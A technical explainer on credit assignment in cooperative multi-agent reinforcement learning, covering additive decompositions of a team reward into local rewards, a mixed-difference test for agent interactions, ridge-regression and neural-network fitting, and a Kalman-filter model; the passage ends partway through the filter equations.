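# Learning local rewards from a team reward: additive decompositions and how they fail when agents interact

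## Team rewards, local rewards and the additive assumption

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. After each step the team receives one number, the team reward, for what its members did together. Nobody can tell from that number alone which agent earned it. One remedy is to work out a local reward for each agent that depends only on that agent's own situation and behaviour. The simplest method assumes that the team reward is the sum of these local rewards and estimates them from recorded play.

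### The terms of reinforcement learning

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. Its environment is whatever it acts on. The state $s$ describes the environment at one moment in enough detail to predict what may happen next. In each state, the agent chooses an action $a$ using its policy $\pi$, a rule that may be random. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number $r(s,a)$. The agent's goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

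Later rewards usually count for less. The discounted return from time $t$ is

$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that is 17 steps away is worth 0.84. The agent therefore has a mild reason to hurry. At $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward counts.

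The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. It includes the rewards expected in later steps, whereas the reward itself covers only the current step.

### One reward for many agents

A team of $n$ agents takes a joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, where $a_i$ is agent $i$'s action. The state often divides in the same way, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$, where the local state $s_i$ might be agent $i$'s position. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the problem as cooperative when all agents share a single joint reward. Each agent has its own policy and usually has to act on its own observations.

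One could in principle treat the team as a single agent, but it would have too many actions to choose from. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}$ joint actions, nearly ten million, in every state. Most methods therefore let each agent learn its own policy, which requires feedback specific to that agent. Credit assignment is the problem of getting that feedback, which *LangMARL* (2026) describes as deriving "agent-specific learning signals from a shared team reward".

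Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Locality Matters*, illustrate the problem with a football team. When a player loses the ball, the coach can reprimand that player, and perhaps those nearby, so they know what to work on. If the coach reprimands all eleven players instead, most of them will look for a mistake they didn't make. Similarly, a learning algorithm that gives every agent the team reward will, after a bad step, discourage whatever each agent was doing, including good passes.

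Learning from a team reward can fail even with two agents. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe an agent that cannot see its teammate and so mistakes the teammate's successes for the result of its own actions. They also describe the "lazy agent". Suppose two players train on the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better shot. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and gets no further practice. When they trained both agents as one central learner, they got policies of this kind, with one agent active and the other idle.

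An agent's own effect on the team reward is harder to detect in a larger team. Suppose that agents contribute independent random amounts to the reward, all with the same variance. Each agent then accounts for half of the reward's variance in a team of two, but only one per cent in a team of a hundred, where it has to detect its own effect among those of ninety-nine others. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in teams of language models that work on a task one after another and share one score, where the variance of a learning signal shared by all agents grows linearly with the size of the team.

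Local rewards remove most of that noise, but an agent that learns only from its local reward has no incentive to account for how its actions affect its teammates' rewards. In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) warn that such agents can become selfish and leave the team worse off. The objective must therefore remain the team's total reward, even when the feedback is local.

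### The additive assumption

Sometimes local rewards exist from the start, and the team reward is their sum. In *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, Chen and Peng (2025) give the example of a ride-hailing company, whose revenue is the sum of what its drivers bring in. In one of the test environments that Zohar and colleagues use, each agent is a cart with a pole to balance, springs connect neighbouring carts, and the team reward is the number of poles still upright. The harder case is when only the team reward is recorded and the local rewards have to be recovered from it.

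The additive assumption is that such parts exist. Formally, each agent $i$ has a function $r_i$ of its own, and whatever the joint state $s$ and the joint action $a$, these functions add up to the team reward:

$$r(s,a)=r_1(s_1,a_1)+r_2(s_2,a_2)+\dots+r_n(s_n,a_n)$$

Zohar and colleagues credit the assumption to Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, who divide the sum by $n$, which changes only the scale. Qu and colleagues take the local rewards as given, whereas Zohar and colleagues want to learn them when only the team reward is available. They do this by regression, adjusting the $r_i$ until their sum predicts the recorded team reward. Deshmukh and colleagues also use a sum, with one term for each agent's action, to model the expected score of a team of language models, and they acknowledge that this gives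 up generality to make the calculation easy.

The formula's main constraint is that each $r_i$ depends only on $s_i$ and $a_i$. If every $r_i$ could depend on the full $s$ and $a$, a split would exist for any team reward. But rewards can sum to the team reward without any of them measuring an agent's contribution. Zohar and colleagues give the simplest example, which sets $r_1=r$ and every other agent's reward to zero. Agent 1 still has to learn from a reward that depends on what everyone does, and the other agents have nothing to learn from. Giving each agent $r/n$ also sums to $r$, but every agent then learns from the same team reward on a smaller scale. Adding a thousand to one agent's reward and subtracting it from another's leaves the sum unchanged too.

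With the restriction in place, $r_1$ cannot depend on anything agent 2 does, so all of its variation comes from agent 1. However, the additive assumption is now a strong one and can be false. It implies that when agent 1 swaps one local state and action for another, the team reward changes by the same amount whatever agent 1's teammates are doing.

The additive assumption is strong. If each of $n$ agents has $m$ possible combinations of local state and action, an arbitrary team reward is a table with $m^n$ entries, each of which can take any value. An additive reward needs at most $nm$ numbers. For five agents with ten combinations each, that is 50 numbers instead of 100,000. A reward table filled in at random would almost never be additive, but people design real reward functions and tend to write them as sums, which is why the assumption is worth considering.

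How much the restriction rules out also depends on what counts as local. Le and Ta point out that their model, in which every agent has its own local state, includes the ordinary model with a single common state, because each agent's local state can be a copy of the full state, so that $s_i=s$. With that choice, the restriction rules out much less. The formula still separates the actions, but it can represent any team reward that depends on the state alone, for instance on all the agents' positions, because agent 1's "local" reward can be the entire team reward. The split is meaningful only if $s_i$ is narrower than the full state, such as agent $i$'s own position.

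### Splitting the reward is not splitting the Q-function

The best-known additive split in this field is of something else. The value-decomposition networks that Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017 approximate the team's Q-function, not its reward, by a sum:

$$Q\big((h_1,\dots,h_n),(a_1,\dots,a_n)\big)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the history of what agent $i$ has observed and done. Each agent's neural network outputs $\tilde Q_i$. Training adds up these outputs and compares the total with the team reward just received plus the discounted value the networks predict for the next step. It then backpropagates the error through the sum to all the networks. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest $\tilde Q_i$. Because the total is a plain sum, these separate choices also maximise it.

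This procedure uses no local reward. Sunehag and colleagues do not require $\tilde Q_i$ to be the Q-function of any particular reward, so each component can take any value as long as the sum is correct. Amato calls the components utilities for this reason. They are useful for choosing actions, but they are not a record of what agent $i$ contributed at a given step. According to Amato, the method is now mostly a baseline because more flexible ways of combining the components often perform better.

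It is tempting to think that an additive reward gives an additive Q-function for free. Half of that is true. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so if the reward splits, then

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

where $Q_i^\pi$ is the expected discounted total of agent $i$'s local rewards. But the arguments on the right are the full $s$ and $a$ again. Agent 1's future rewards depend on its future states, and its teammates may have a hand in those. Qu and colleagues make the same observation about their networks, where each agent's Q-function depends on the states and actions of the entire network even though its reward is purely local.

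In ride-hailing, the drivers' fares add up exactly to the team reward, but once one driver accepts an order, no other driver can take it. A driver's expected earnings over the next hour therefore depend on who else is parked nearby. Chen and Peng worked out when this sort of coupling stops the Q-function from splitting exactly into one-agent terms. They assume an additive reward and look at the transition matrix, which gives the probability of moving from each joint state and action to the next under a fixed policy. They call two agents separable if this matrix is a weighted combination of matrices in which the two move independently, with weights that sum to one (some may be negative). If the agents are separable, the Q-function splits exactly. Conversely, if it splits exactly for every possible pair of local rewards, and $\gamma$ is above zero, the agents must be separable.

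Separable agents need not be independent. Suppose a dispatcher tosses a coin to decide which of two drivers gets the next order. The drivers' actions are perfectly correlated, since exactly one of them drives. But the table is an equal mixture of two cases, "A drives and B waits" and the reverse, and within each case they move independently, so the Q-function still splits into a sum of one term per driver.

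Assuming that the reward is additive is thus more modest than assuming that the Q-function is, because it concerns only one step and does not restrict how agents affect each other's futures. It is also easier to work with, because the team reward is in the data, whereas a Q-function is a prediction that shifts whenever the policies change. In a one-step game the two assumptions are the same, because there are no future rewards and the Q-function equals the reward.

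### The landmark game

A very small game shows most of what can go wrong with an additive split. It simplifies an example that Zohar and colleagues used to show such a split failing. Two agents move around near one landmark. The team reward is 1 if one or both agents stand on the landmark, and 0 otherwise.

Let $x_i$ be 1 when agent $i$ is on the landmark and 0 when it is not. Nothing else about the agents affects the reward, so $x_i$ can take the place of the pair $(s_i,a_i)$, and the whole team reward fits in a table of four entries:

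| | Agent 2 off the landmark ($x_2=0$) | Agent 2 on the landmark ($x_2=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 off the landmark ($x_1=0$)** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 on the landmark ($x_1=1$)** | 1 | 1 |

In symbols, $r(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$. We assume that, in the recorded play, each agent has the same probability $p$ of being on the landmark at a given step. This probability is small when the agents wander at random on a large map, and it rises as they learn to head for the landmark.

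## Deciding whether a team reward can be split by agent

In the landmark game, an agent that steps onto an empty landmark adds 1 to the team reward, but an agent that joins a teammate on a landmark adds nothing. The reward is therefore not additive, because in a sum each agent's move would add the same amount whatever the others did. This suggests a test to run before fitting anything, using only the team reward at a few chosen points.

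### The mixed difference

Take two agents with two options each, labelled 0 and 1. Their mixed difference is

$$D=r(1,1)-r(1,0)-r(0,1)+r(0,0)$$

Grouping the terms shows what it measures:

$$D=\big[r(1,1)-r(0,1)\big]-\big[r(1,0)-r(0,0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain when agent 1 switches from 0 to 1 while agent 2 stays at 1, and the second is the gain from the same switch while agent 2 stays at 0. If the two gains differ, the agents interact. *Function Trees* (2024) likewise defines two variables as interacting when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

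With more agents and more options, pick two agents $i$ and $j$, let $i$ switch from $u$ to $u'$ and $j$ from $v$ to $v'$, and hold everyone else at some setting $z$:

$$D_{ij}=r(u',v',z)-r(u',v,z)-r(u,v',z)+r(u,v,z)$$

Each option is a combination of local state and action, as $x_i$ was in the landmark game. The team reward is additive exactly when $D_{ij}$ is zero for every pair of agents, every choice of options and every $z$.

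One direction is immediate, since every term cancels when $r$ is a sum of one-agent terms. For the other, start from a baseline at which every agent takes option 0, and reach the joint choice $x$ by switching one agent at a time. The total change in the reward is the sum of the changes at each switch. Because all the mixed differences are zero, agent $i$'s switch is worth the same however many teammates have already switched, so it is worth what it would have been worth from the baseline. Therefore

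$$r(x)=r(0)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,0_{-i})-r(0)\big]$$

where $0_{-i}$ means that everyone except $i$ stays at option 0. Each bracket depends on one agent only, so the brackets are local rewards, and the constant $r(0)$ can go to any agent.

*Markov Property in Generative Classifiers* (Varando, Bielza and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general version for functions of any finite number of categorical variables. It also shows that if the differences from one reference option are zero everywhere, so are the differences from any other. With ten options per agent, we therefore need to check only 81 differences for each pair of agents and each $z$, instead of 2,025.

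### Overlap, complementarity and parity

Four small rewards show what the mixed difference can look like:

| Team reward | $r(0,0)$ | $r(0,1)$ | $r(1,0)$ | $r(1,1)$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum: 1 for each agent that chooses 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Landmark game | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Task that needs both agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Parity game: +1 if the choices match, −1 if not | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | +4 |

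The landmark game is a case of overlap. Either agent can do the whole job, so together they earn less than the sum of what each earns alone, and $D$ is negative. Mathematicians call a reward submodular if $D$ is never positive, whichever groups of agents one compares. The third game, which could represent two robots lifting a crate, is a case of complementarity. The agents need each other, so $D$ is positive.

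The parity game also has a positive $D$, but here the sign depends only on how the options are labelled. Two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Switching sides gains or loses 2 depending on the other driver, so neither side is better in itself. Swapping the names "left" and "right" for only one driver changes $D$ from +4 to −4. In the landmark game the sign is meaningful because option 0 means being absent. Parity is the worst case for a split by agent, and an additive fit to evenly mixed play gives neither driver any credit.

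The size of $D$ also sets a minimum on the largest error of any additive reward. An additive prediction has a mixed difference of zero, so the absolute values of its four errors must sum to at least $|D|$, and at least one of them must be $|D|/4$ or larger. Any additive split of the landmark game is wrong by at least 0.25 somewhere. For the parity game the minimum is 1, which is also the largest error from predicting zero everywhere.

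### What the test costs

Suppose that a simulator lets the tester place the agents anywhere and read off the team reward. With $n$ two-option agents, testing every pair at one baseline takes one evaluation of the baseline, $n$ with a single agent switched and $n(n-1)/2$ with two switched:

$$1+n+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Checking every pair of 15 agents from one baseline takes 121 evaluations, which is very little computation compared with training, but the result applies only to that baseline. Suppose a crate takes three robots to lift, so the reward is zero whenever fewer than three help. From a baseline with nobody helping, every pair has a mixed difference of zero. The interaction shows up only if a third robot is already helping in the baseline.

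A complete check for 15 agents needs all $2^{15}=32{,}768$ rewards. Random testing can take fewer evaluations, and it can show that interactions are uncommon, but it cannot rule them out. Each draw picks a pair of agents and a setting for all the others at random, then computes the mixed difference with four evaluations. If one draw in a hundred would reveal an interaction, 300 draws find at least one with a probability of about 95 per cent. But a reward that needs all 15 agents gives a nonzero mixed difference in only one of the 8,192 settings of the other 13. Detecting this interaction with the same probability takes about 24,500 draws, or 98,000 evaluations, three times as many as the complete table.

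Researchers in black-box optimisation use the same differences to find out which variables they can optimise separately. *An Enhanced Differential Grouping Method for Large-Scale Overlapping Problems* (2024) describes a method that switches whole groups of variables at once and looks inside a group only when it finds an interaction. The number of evaluations then grows as $N\log N$ in the number of variables $N$, whereas testing every pair grows as $N^2$. With team rewards, this method can miss interactions. If agent 1 overlaps with agent 2 and complements agent 3 to the same degree, the two effects cancel when agents 2 and 3 switch together.

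The test also needs a threshold above zero, because computed rewards have rounding errors and measured rewards have noise. According to *An Enhanced Differential Grouping Method for Large-Scale Overlapping Problems*, a fixed threshold often groups variables poorly, and a later method improved on it by adapting the threshold to the function's values and the number of variables. A mixed difference is noisier than a single reward. If each reading has independent noise with standard deviation 0.5, $D$ has a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the effect in the landmark game. Averaging 16 readings at each of the four points reduces this to 0.25.

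Does a reward that almost passes lie close to an additive one? Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2016), in *Approximate Modularity Revisited*, answer this for two-option agents, using a stronger test that compares groups. Let $f(S)$ be the reward when exactly the agents in $S$ choose option 1. If

$$|f(S)+f(T)-f(S\cup T)-f(S\cap T)|\le\varepsilon$$

for all groups $S$ and $T$, then some additive reward is within $12.65\,\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere, however large the team.

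The same guarantee does not hold if only the pairwise differences are below $\varepsilon$, because small interactions add up. Suppose every pair of agents that both choose 1 earns a bonus of $\varepsilon$. In a team of 15, each pairwise difference is $\varepsilon$, but switching seven agents to 1 is worth $56\,\varepsilon$ more if the other eight have already switched than if none of them have. A tolerance that is reasonable for two agents may therefore be far too loose for a large team.

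### Interaction in the reward and in the dynamics

The mixed difference is about the reward at a single step. Agents can also interact through the dynamics, when one agent's current action changes the states that others will be in later.

The spring-linked carts of Zohar and colleagues interact only through their effects on each other's next states. A fallen pole reduces the team reward by 1 whatever the other poles are doing, so every mixed difference is zero. But pushing one cart pulls on its neighbours, and the disturbance can travel down the line and topple a pole several carts away. Le and Ta represent the two kinds of interaction with separate graphs, one for agents' immediate effects on each other's current rewards and one for their effects on each other's next states.

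It is just as common for agents to interact only through the reward. If the two agents in the landmark game can pass through each other, neither affects where the other goes, but their reward still interacts. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) notes that problems with independent transitions are still not trivial, because the reward may depend on the agents jointly.

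### When agents can be optimised separately

Even when a team reward is a sum of local rewards, agents that each maximise their own part may not maximise the total. For example, a cart may keep its own pole up with pushes that make its neighbour's pole fall. When Zohar and colleagues trained 15 carts independently, each on the reward for its own pole, the carts learned quickly but settled on a worse policy than carts trained to cooperate.

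*Reachability-Certified Subteam Decomposition for Locally Interacting Multi-Agent MDPs* (Wang, Cao and Tang, 2026) gives conditions under which separately optimising fixed subteams of one or more agents is exact. Each agent's next state must depend only on its own state and action, every combination of the subteams' actions must be allowed, and no reward term may involve agents from different subteams. The current reward plus the discounted value of what follows, which is maximised at each step, is then a sum with one part per subteam. Each subteam's action affects only its own part, so the subteams' best actions together form the best joint action.

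The condition on actions matters because a split that is exact for evaluating a fixed policy may still be unsuitable for choosing actions. In the earlier example of a dispatcher who tosses a coin to assign an order, the Q-function splits exactly into one term per driver. But if each driver then chose whatever was best for that driver, both might accept the same order, which only one can take. Chen and Peng's separability condition concerns evaluating a fixed policy.

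Chen and Peng also bound the error for two agents that are not separable. Let $E$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, between the actual transitions and the nearest separable ones. If the local rewards are at most $R_A$ and $R_B$ in size, the split Q-function is wrong by at most

$$\frac{4\gamma E(R_A+R_B)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound is useful only when the agents do not look far ahead. With $E=0.01$ and local rewards of at most 1, the bound is 7.2 for $\gamma=0.9$, and the true Q-function lies between −20 and 20. For $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 792 and the true Q-function lies between −200 and 200, so the bound does not rule out any value in that range.

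What if some reward terms do link the subteams? Wang and colleagues plan as if those terms did not exist, then run the resulting policies in the real environment. Their model has rewards for single agents and for pairs, and a pair's reward is zero unless the two are within a certain range. Since each agent has a maximum speed, their current distance gives a number of steps $\tau$ before which they cannot interact. If the pair's reward is at most $\lambda$ in size, deleting it changes the value of any fixed policy that depends only on the current state by at most

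$$\frac{\lambda\,\gamma^{\tau}}{1-\gamma}$$

Summing this over all deleted pairs gives a total $B$. A team that plans optimally without the deleted terms loses at most $2B$ compared with the best possible joint policy. The bound is $2B$ because deleting the terms can undervalue the best policy by up to $B$ and overvalue the chosen policy by up to $B$.

The landmark game has reward $r=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, so its pair term is $-x_1x_2$ and $\lambda=1$. Suppose the agents start 20 cells apart with the landmark halfway between them, each moves one cell per step, and $\gamma=0.9$. They cannot meet for 10 steps, so $B=0.9^{10}/0.1\approx3.49$. Without the pair term, the best plan is for both to walk to the landmark and stay there, with a predicted value of 6.97. The true value is 3.49, so the prediction is too high by exactly $B$. The plan is still optimal, because no other policy covers the landmark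 sooner. With a second landmark on the map, the same error could lose a lot of reward, since both agents might settle on the nearer landmark and leave the other empty.

Wang and colleagues show that neither $B$ nor $2B$ can be improved in general. Their example for $2B$ has no local rewards, only a term that pays $+b$ for one joint action and $-b$ for another. Deleting that term gives both actions the same value, so the planner may pick the one that pays $-b$.

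$B$ can also be used to choose which agents to group together. In a simulated corridor with five agents, picking the subteams with the smallest $B$ reduced the average loss by 56 per cent compared with the average over all groupings of the same sizes. The reduction was only 3 per cent in a second set of corridors, where useful grouping depended on something $B$ left out. Results with 8 to 20 agents were mixed, and a simpler score that ignored the time before contact did better. The guarantee on losses does not cover coupled dynamics, such as those of the carts with springs.

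Sometimes a link between agents disappears partway through a task. *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions (Extended version)* (2015) covers agents that move independently but share some rewards. Once two groups of agents have no possible future rewards in common, their joint return from then on is the sum of their separate returns, and a planner can handle each group separately without any loss.

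### Changing what counts as local

If a reward fails the test, giving each agent more information can sometimes make it additive. For example, when the team reward is the number of landmarks covered, each agent on a landmark can observe the number $c$ of agents there, including itself, and receive $1/c$. One agent alone receives 1, and two agents on the same landmark receive ½ each, so the individual rewards sum to the team reward for any number of agents and landmarks. Zohar and colleagues added this count to the agents' observations in their navigation experiments to make the reward additive.

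The local reward now depends on the other agents too. When agent 2 joins agent 1 on the landmark, agent 1's reward drops from 1 to ½ although agent 1 did nothing, and agent 2 gains ½ without adding anything to the team reward. An agent that learns only from its local reward may prefer sharing a nearby landmark for ½ to walking to an empty one, where it would add a full point to the team reward.

The mixed difference of the original game is still −1. The new split is possible despite this because the agents' local inputs can no longer vary independently. For example, agent 1 cannot observe a count of 2 while agent 2 is elsewhere. The interaction is now in the dynamics instead of the reward, since agent 1's next observation depends on where agent 2 goes. This breaks the first of Wang and colleagues' conditions, so the agents still cannot safely optimise their rewards separately.

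If each agent observes the full state, the restriction to local inputs rules out very little. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) therefore requires that the parts sum correctly, that each part is non-trivial, and that an agent can obtain each part without also collecting the others. For a team, a simpler safeguard is to fix what each agent's local input may contain before running the test, and to count any information about teammates added later as an interaction that the split has hidden.

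## Fitting local rewards to the team reward

After deciding what each agent's local input may contain, we can estimate the local rewards from recorded play. Each record contains the joint state, the joint action and the team reward. We look for the additive fit, which is the sum of one-agent terms that best predicts the team reward on those records. If every agent has only a few possible actions, we can find this fit with a single matrix calculation. For continuous inputs such as positions and speeds, we use neural networks. An agent that cannot see its teammates needs a different model.

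### Ridge regression on a table of actions

Deshmukh and colleagues study teams in which each of $K$ agents chooses one of $A$ actions and the team then gets one score. Their method, COSAC, estimates a number $\varphi_k(a_k)$ for each agent and action, so there are $d=KA$ unknowns. It uses one-hot encoding to represent each joint action as a row of $d$ zeros and ones, with a single 1 in each agent's block to mark the chosen action. For three agents with actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the joint action $(\alpha,\beta,\alpha)$ becomes $(1,0\mid 0,1\mid 1,0)$. Multiplying this row by the list of unknowns adds up the numbers for the agents' chosen actions.

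Stack the rows of $N$ records into a matrix $\Psi$ and their team rewards into a vector $r$. Ridge regression chooses the $\varphi$ that minimises

$$\lVert r-\Psi\varphi\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\varphi\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is a penalty on large numbers whose weight $\lambda$ is positive. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\varphi=(\lambda I+\Psi^\top\Psi)^{-1}\Psi^\top r$$

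Take two agents with actions 0 and 1, and one record of each joint action. The team rewards are $r(0,0)=0$, $r(0,1)=2$, $r(1,0)=3$ and $r(1,1)=5$. The mixed difference is $5-3-2+0=0$, so an exact split exists. With the columns in the order "agent 1 chose 0, agent 1 chose 1, agent 2 chose 0, agent 2 chose 1", we get

$$\Psi=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\1&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Psi^\top\Psi=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1&1\\0&2&1&1\\1&1&2&0\\1&1&0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad
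\Psi^\top r=\begin{pmatrix}2\\8\\3\\7\end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry of $\Psi^\top r$ is the total team reward over the records that contain a given action. The 8, for example, is the 3 and the 5 that the team earned when agent 1 chose action 1. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the solution approaches

$$\hat\varphi_1=(-0.25,\;2.75),\qquad \hat\varphi_2=(0.25,\;2.25)$$

These numbers reproduce all four rewards. Switching from action 0 to action 1 raises the team reward by 3 for agent 1 and by 2 for agent 2. Only these differences are meaningful, since adding a constant to one agent's numbers and subtracting it from the other's leaves the team reward unchanged. For the same reason, $\Psi^\top\Psi$ has no inverse, so the formula works only when $\lambda > 0$.

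The penalty also shrinks the estimates. With $\lambda=1$, the solution is $(0,2)$ for agent 1 and $(\tfrac13,\tfrac53)$ for agent 2, so agent 1's switch appears to be worth 2 instead of 3. More data reduces this shrinkage. With ten records of each joint action, $\lambda=1$ has the same effect as $\lambda=0.1$ with one record of each, and the estimate rises to 2.86. Deshmukh and colleagues used $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.1 in simulated games with 16 or 32 records per batch. They used $\lambda=1$ for a team of language models with only eight records per batch, where the shrinkage matters more.

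An action that an agent never tried gets an estimate of exactly zero, which can be misleading. If we remove the two records in which agent 2 chose action 1 and use a very small $\lambda$, the fit gives agent 2 a value of 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1. Action 1 then looks worse by 1, although it is better by 2.

Solving the equations takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. In the largest simulated team, with 16 agents and four actions each, $d$ is 64 and $d^3$ is about 260,000, which is negligible. When the agents' rewards were additive, the error in COSAC's credit for each agent barely changed as the team grew to 16 agents. Interactions increased the error. In a team of four where pair effects varied as much as individual ones, COSAC's mean squared error was 0.92, compared with 1.76 for C3, a method that replays parts of the task with changed actions and needs an extra reward evaluation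 each time.

The encoding requires each agent's output to be represented as one of a short list of options. When four language models answered multiple-choice questions, COSAC sorted each model's output into one of five groups: A, B, C, D or no valid answer. For program-writing, it used a fixed encoder to convert each text into a vector, then assigned the vector to a bin. Two texts in the same bin get the same estimate, even if only one contains a bug. The program-writing fit also included terms for pairs of agents.

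States make the table much larger. An agent on a grid of 100 cells with five actions needs 500 columns, so 15 agents need 7,500, and $d^3$ is about $4\times10^{11}$. Even if the computation is feasible, each cell has its own number, so fitting one cell's number doesn't help estimate the next cell's.

### Neural networks trained on the sum

A neural network can take positions and speeds as inputs directly and give similar outputs for similar situations. Zohar and colleagues use one for each agent in LOMAQ, their algorithm for training teams. Agent $i$'s network outputs $r_i^\phi(s_i,a_i)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network weights. Training minimises the average of

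$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^\phi(s_i,a_i)-r(s,a)\Big)^2$$

The procedure runs alongside the agents' own learning:

1. The agents play an episode, and the program stores each step's states, actions and team reward in a replay memory.
2. The program draws a random batch of five stored episodes.
3. For each step in the batch, every agent's network computes a local reward from that agent's state and action alone.
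4. The program adds up the outputs, compares the total with the recorded team reward and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error.

Fitting the sum to the team reward separates the agents' contributions only by comparing records. The derivative of the squared error is $2(\sum_j r_j^\phi-r)$ for every agent's output, so a single record pushes all the outputs in the same direction by the same amount. In the example with rewards 0, 2, 3 and 5, suppose each agent has a table instead of a network, with all entries starting at zero. Over the four records, the first update to agent 1's entry for action 1 is proportional to $3+5=8$, and the first update to its entry for action 0 is proportional to $0+2=2$. Repeating these updates with small steps leads to the same values as ridge regression with a vanishing penalty.

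If the reward does not depend on which agent is which, Zohar and colleagues use the same weights for all the networks. Each step of a 15-agent game then gives the shared network 15 inputs to learn from, and a larger team needs no additional weights. But sharing weights also assumes that the same input earns the same local reward for every agent. In the example, agent 1's switch is worth 3 and agent 2's is worth 2. A shared network that receives only the action has to give both switches the same value, and its best fit is 2.5 for each. Including the agent's identity in the input would solve this.

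Zohar and colleagues use feed-forward reward networks, which have no memory of earlier steps, because the reward at a step should depend only on that step. LOMAQ's action-choosing networks are recurrent, meaning they carry information from one step to the next, because an agent may need to remember what it has seen.

Another version restricts each local reward to a few possible values, such as 0 and 1. It converged very well for small teams, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of agents. Fifteen agents with two possible values each have 32,768 combinations. All the reported experiments use the squared-error version.

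### What a tolerance of 1.5 allows

A poorly fitted split could train the agents on false rewards. LOMAQ therefore uses the local rewards at a step only if

$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^\phi(s_i,a_i)-r(s,a)\Big|\le\Delta$$

and otherwise discards them. Zohar and colleagues set $\Delta$ to $0.1$ per agent, which is 1.5 for their teams of 15.

This is a loose tolerance for a team reward that counts upright poles or covered landmarks. The networks can count one fallen pole as upright, an error of 1, and still pass. The error averages 0.1 per agent, but it can all come from one agent. Errors can also cancel. If one agent's local reward is 5 too high and another's is 5 too low, the sum is correct and the split passes.

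A split can even pass without containing any information. Suppose the team has become fairly skilled and keeps between 12 and 15 poles upright at every step. Networks that ignore their inputs and always output 0.9 predict a total of 13.5, which is never off by more than 1.5. Every agent would then get the same reward whatever it did. A better check compares the squared error on new records with the squared error from always predicting the average. Deshmukh and colleagues report this comparison in one of their experiments as $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than the average.

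Because the tolerance grows with the team, the rule is also less sensitive to interactions in larger teams. For the two-agent landmark game, the same formula gives $\Delta=0.2$. This is below the minimum error of 0.25, so the rule would reject any additive split in at least one of the four situations. In a team of 15, counting one shared landmark twice gives an error of 1, which would be within the tolerance.

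### Estimating one agent's reward without seeing the others

Ridge regression and LOMAQ both need a record of what every agent did. Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003), in *All learning is local*, consider an agent that sees only its own surroundings and the team reward. It cannot fit a term for each teammate, so their model combines everyone else's contribution into a single drifting term:

$$g_t=r(i_t)+b_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t+z_t$$

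Here $g_t$ is the team reward at time $t$, $i_t$ is the agent's local state, and $r(i)$ is the agent's own reward in state $i$. The term $b_t$ covers everything else, and $z_t$ is a normally distributed random change with mean zero and variance $q$.

The agent can tell the two parts apart because $r(i)$ is fixed for each state while $b_t$ changes gradually. If the agent returns to a state and the team reward is higher than last time, $b_t$ must have risen. If it moves to a different state and the team reward jumps, most of the jump probably comes from the difference in $r$ between the two states.

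A Kalman filter turns this reasoning into a calculation. It is a standard method for tracking hidden quantities from a series of readings, and it maintains both an estimate of each quantity and a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The hidden quantities here are the agent's rewards in its $m$ states and the current drift, $x=(r(1),\dots,r(m),b)$. Let $C$ be a row of zeros with a 1 in the position of the current state and another in the last position, so that $Cx=r(i_t)+b_t$. Let $P$ be the covariance matrix of the errors in the estimate $\hat x$, and let $Q$ be a matrix of zeros except for $q$ in the corner that belongs to $b$. At each step, the filter computes

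$$P'=P+Q$$
$$G=\frac{P'C^\top}{CP'C^\top}$$
$$\hat x\leftarrow\hat x+G\,(g_t-C\hat x)$$
$$P\leftarrow(I-GC)P'$$

The first line increases the uncertainty about $b$ because $b$ may have drifted. The second line computes the gain $G$, which determines how to divide the difference between the actual and predicted team reward among the estimates. More uncertain estimates get a larger share of the correction. The last two lines update the estimates and their uncertainty.

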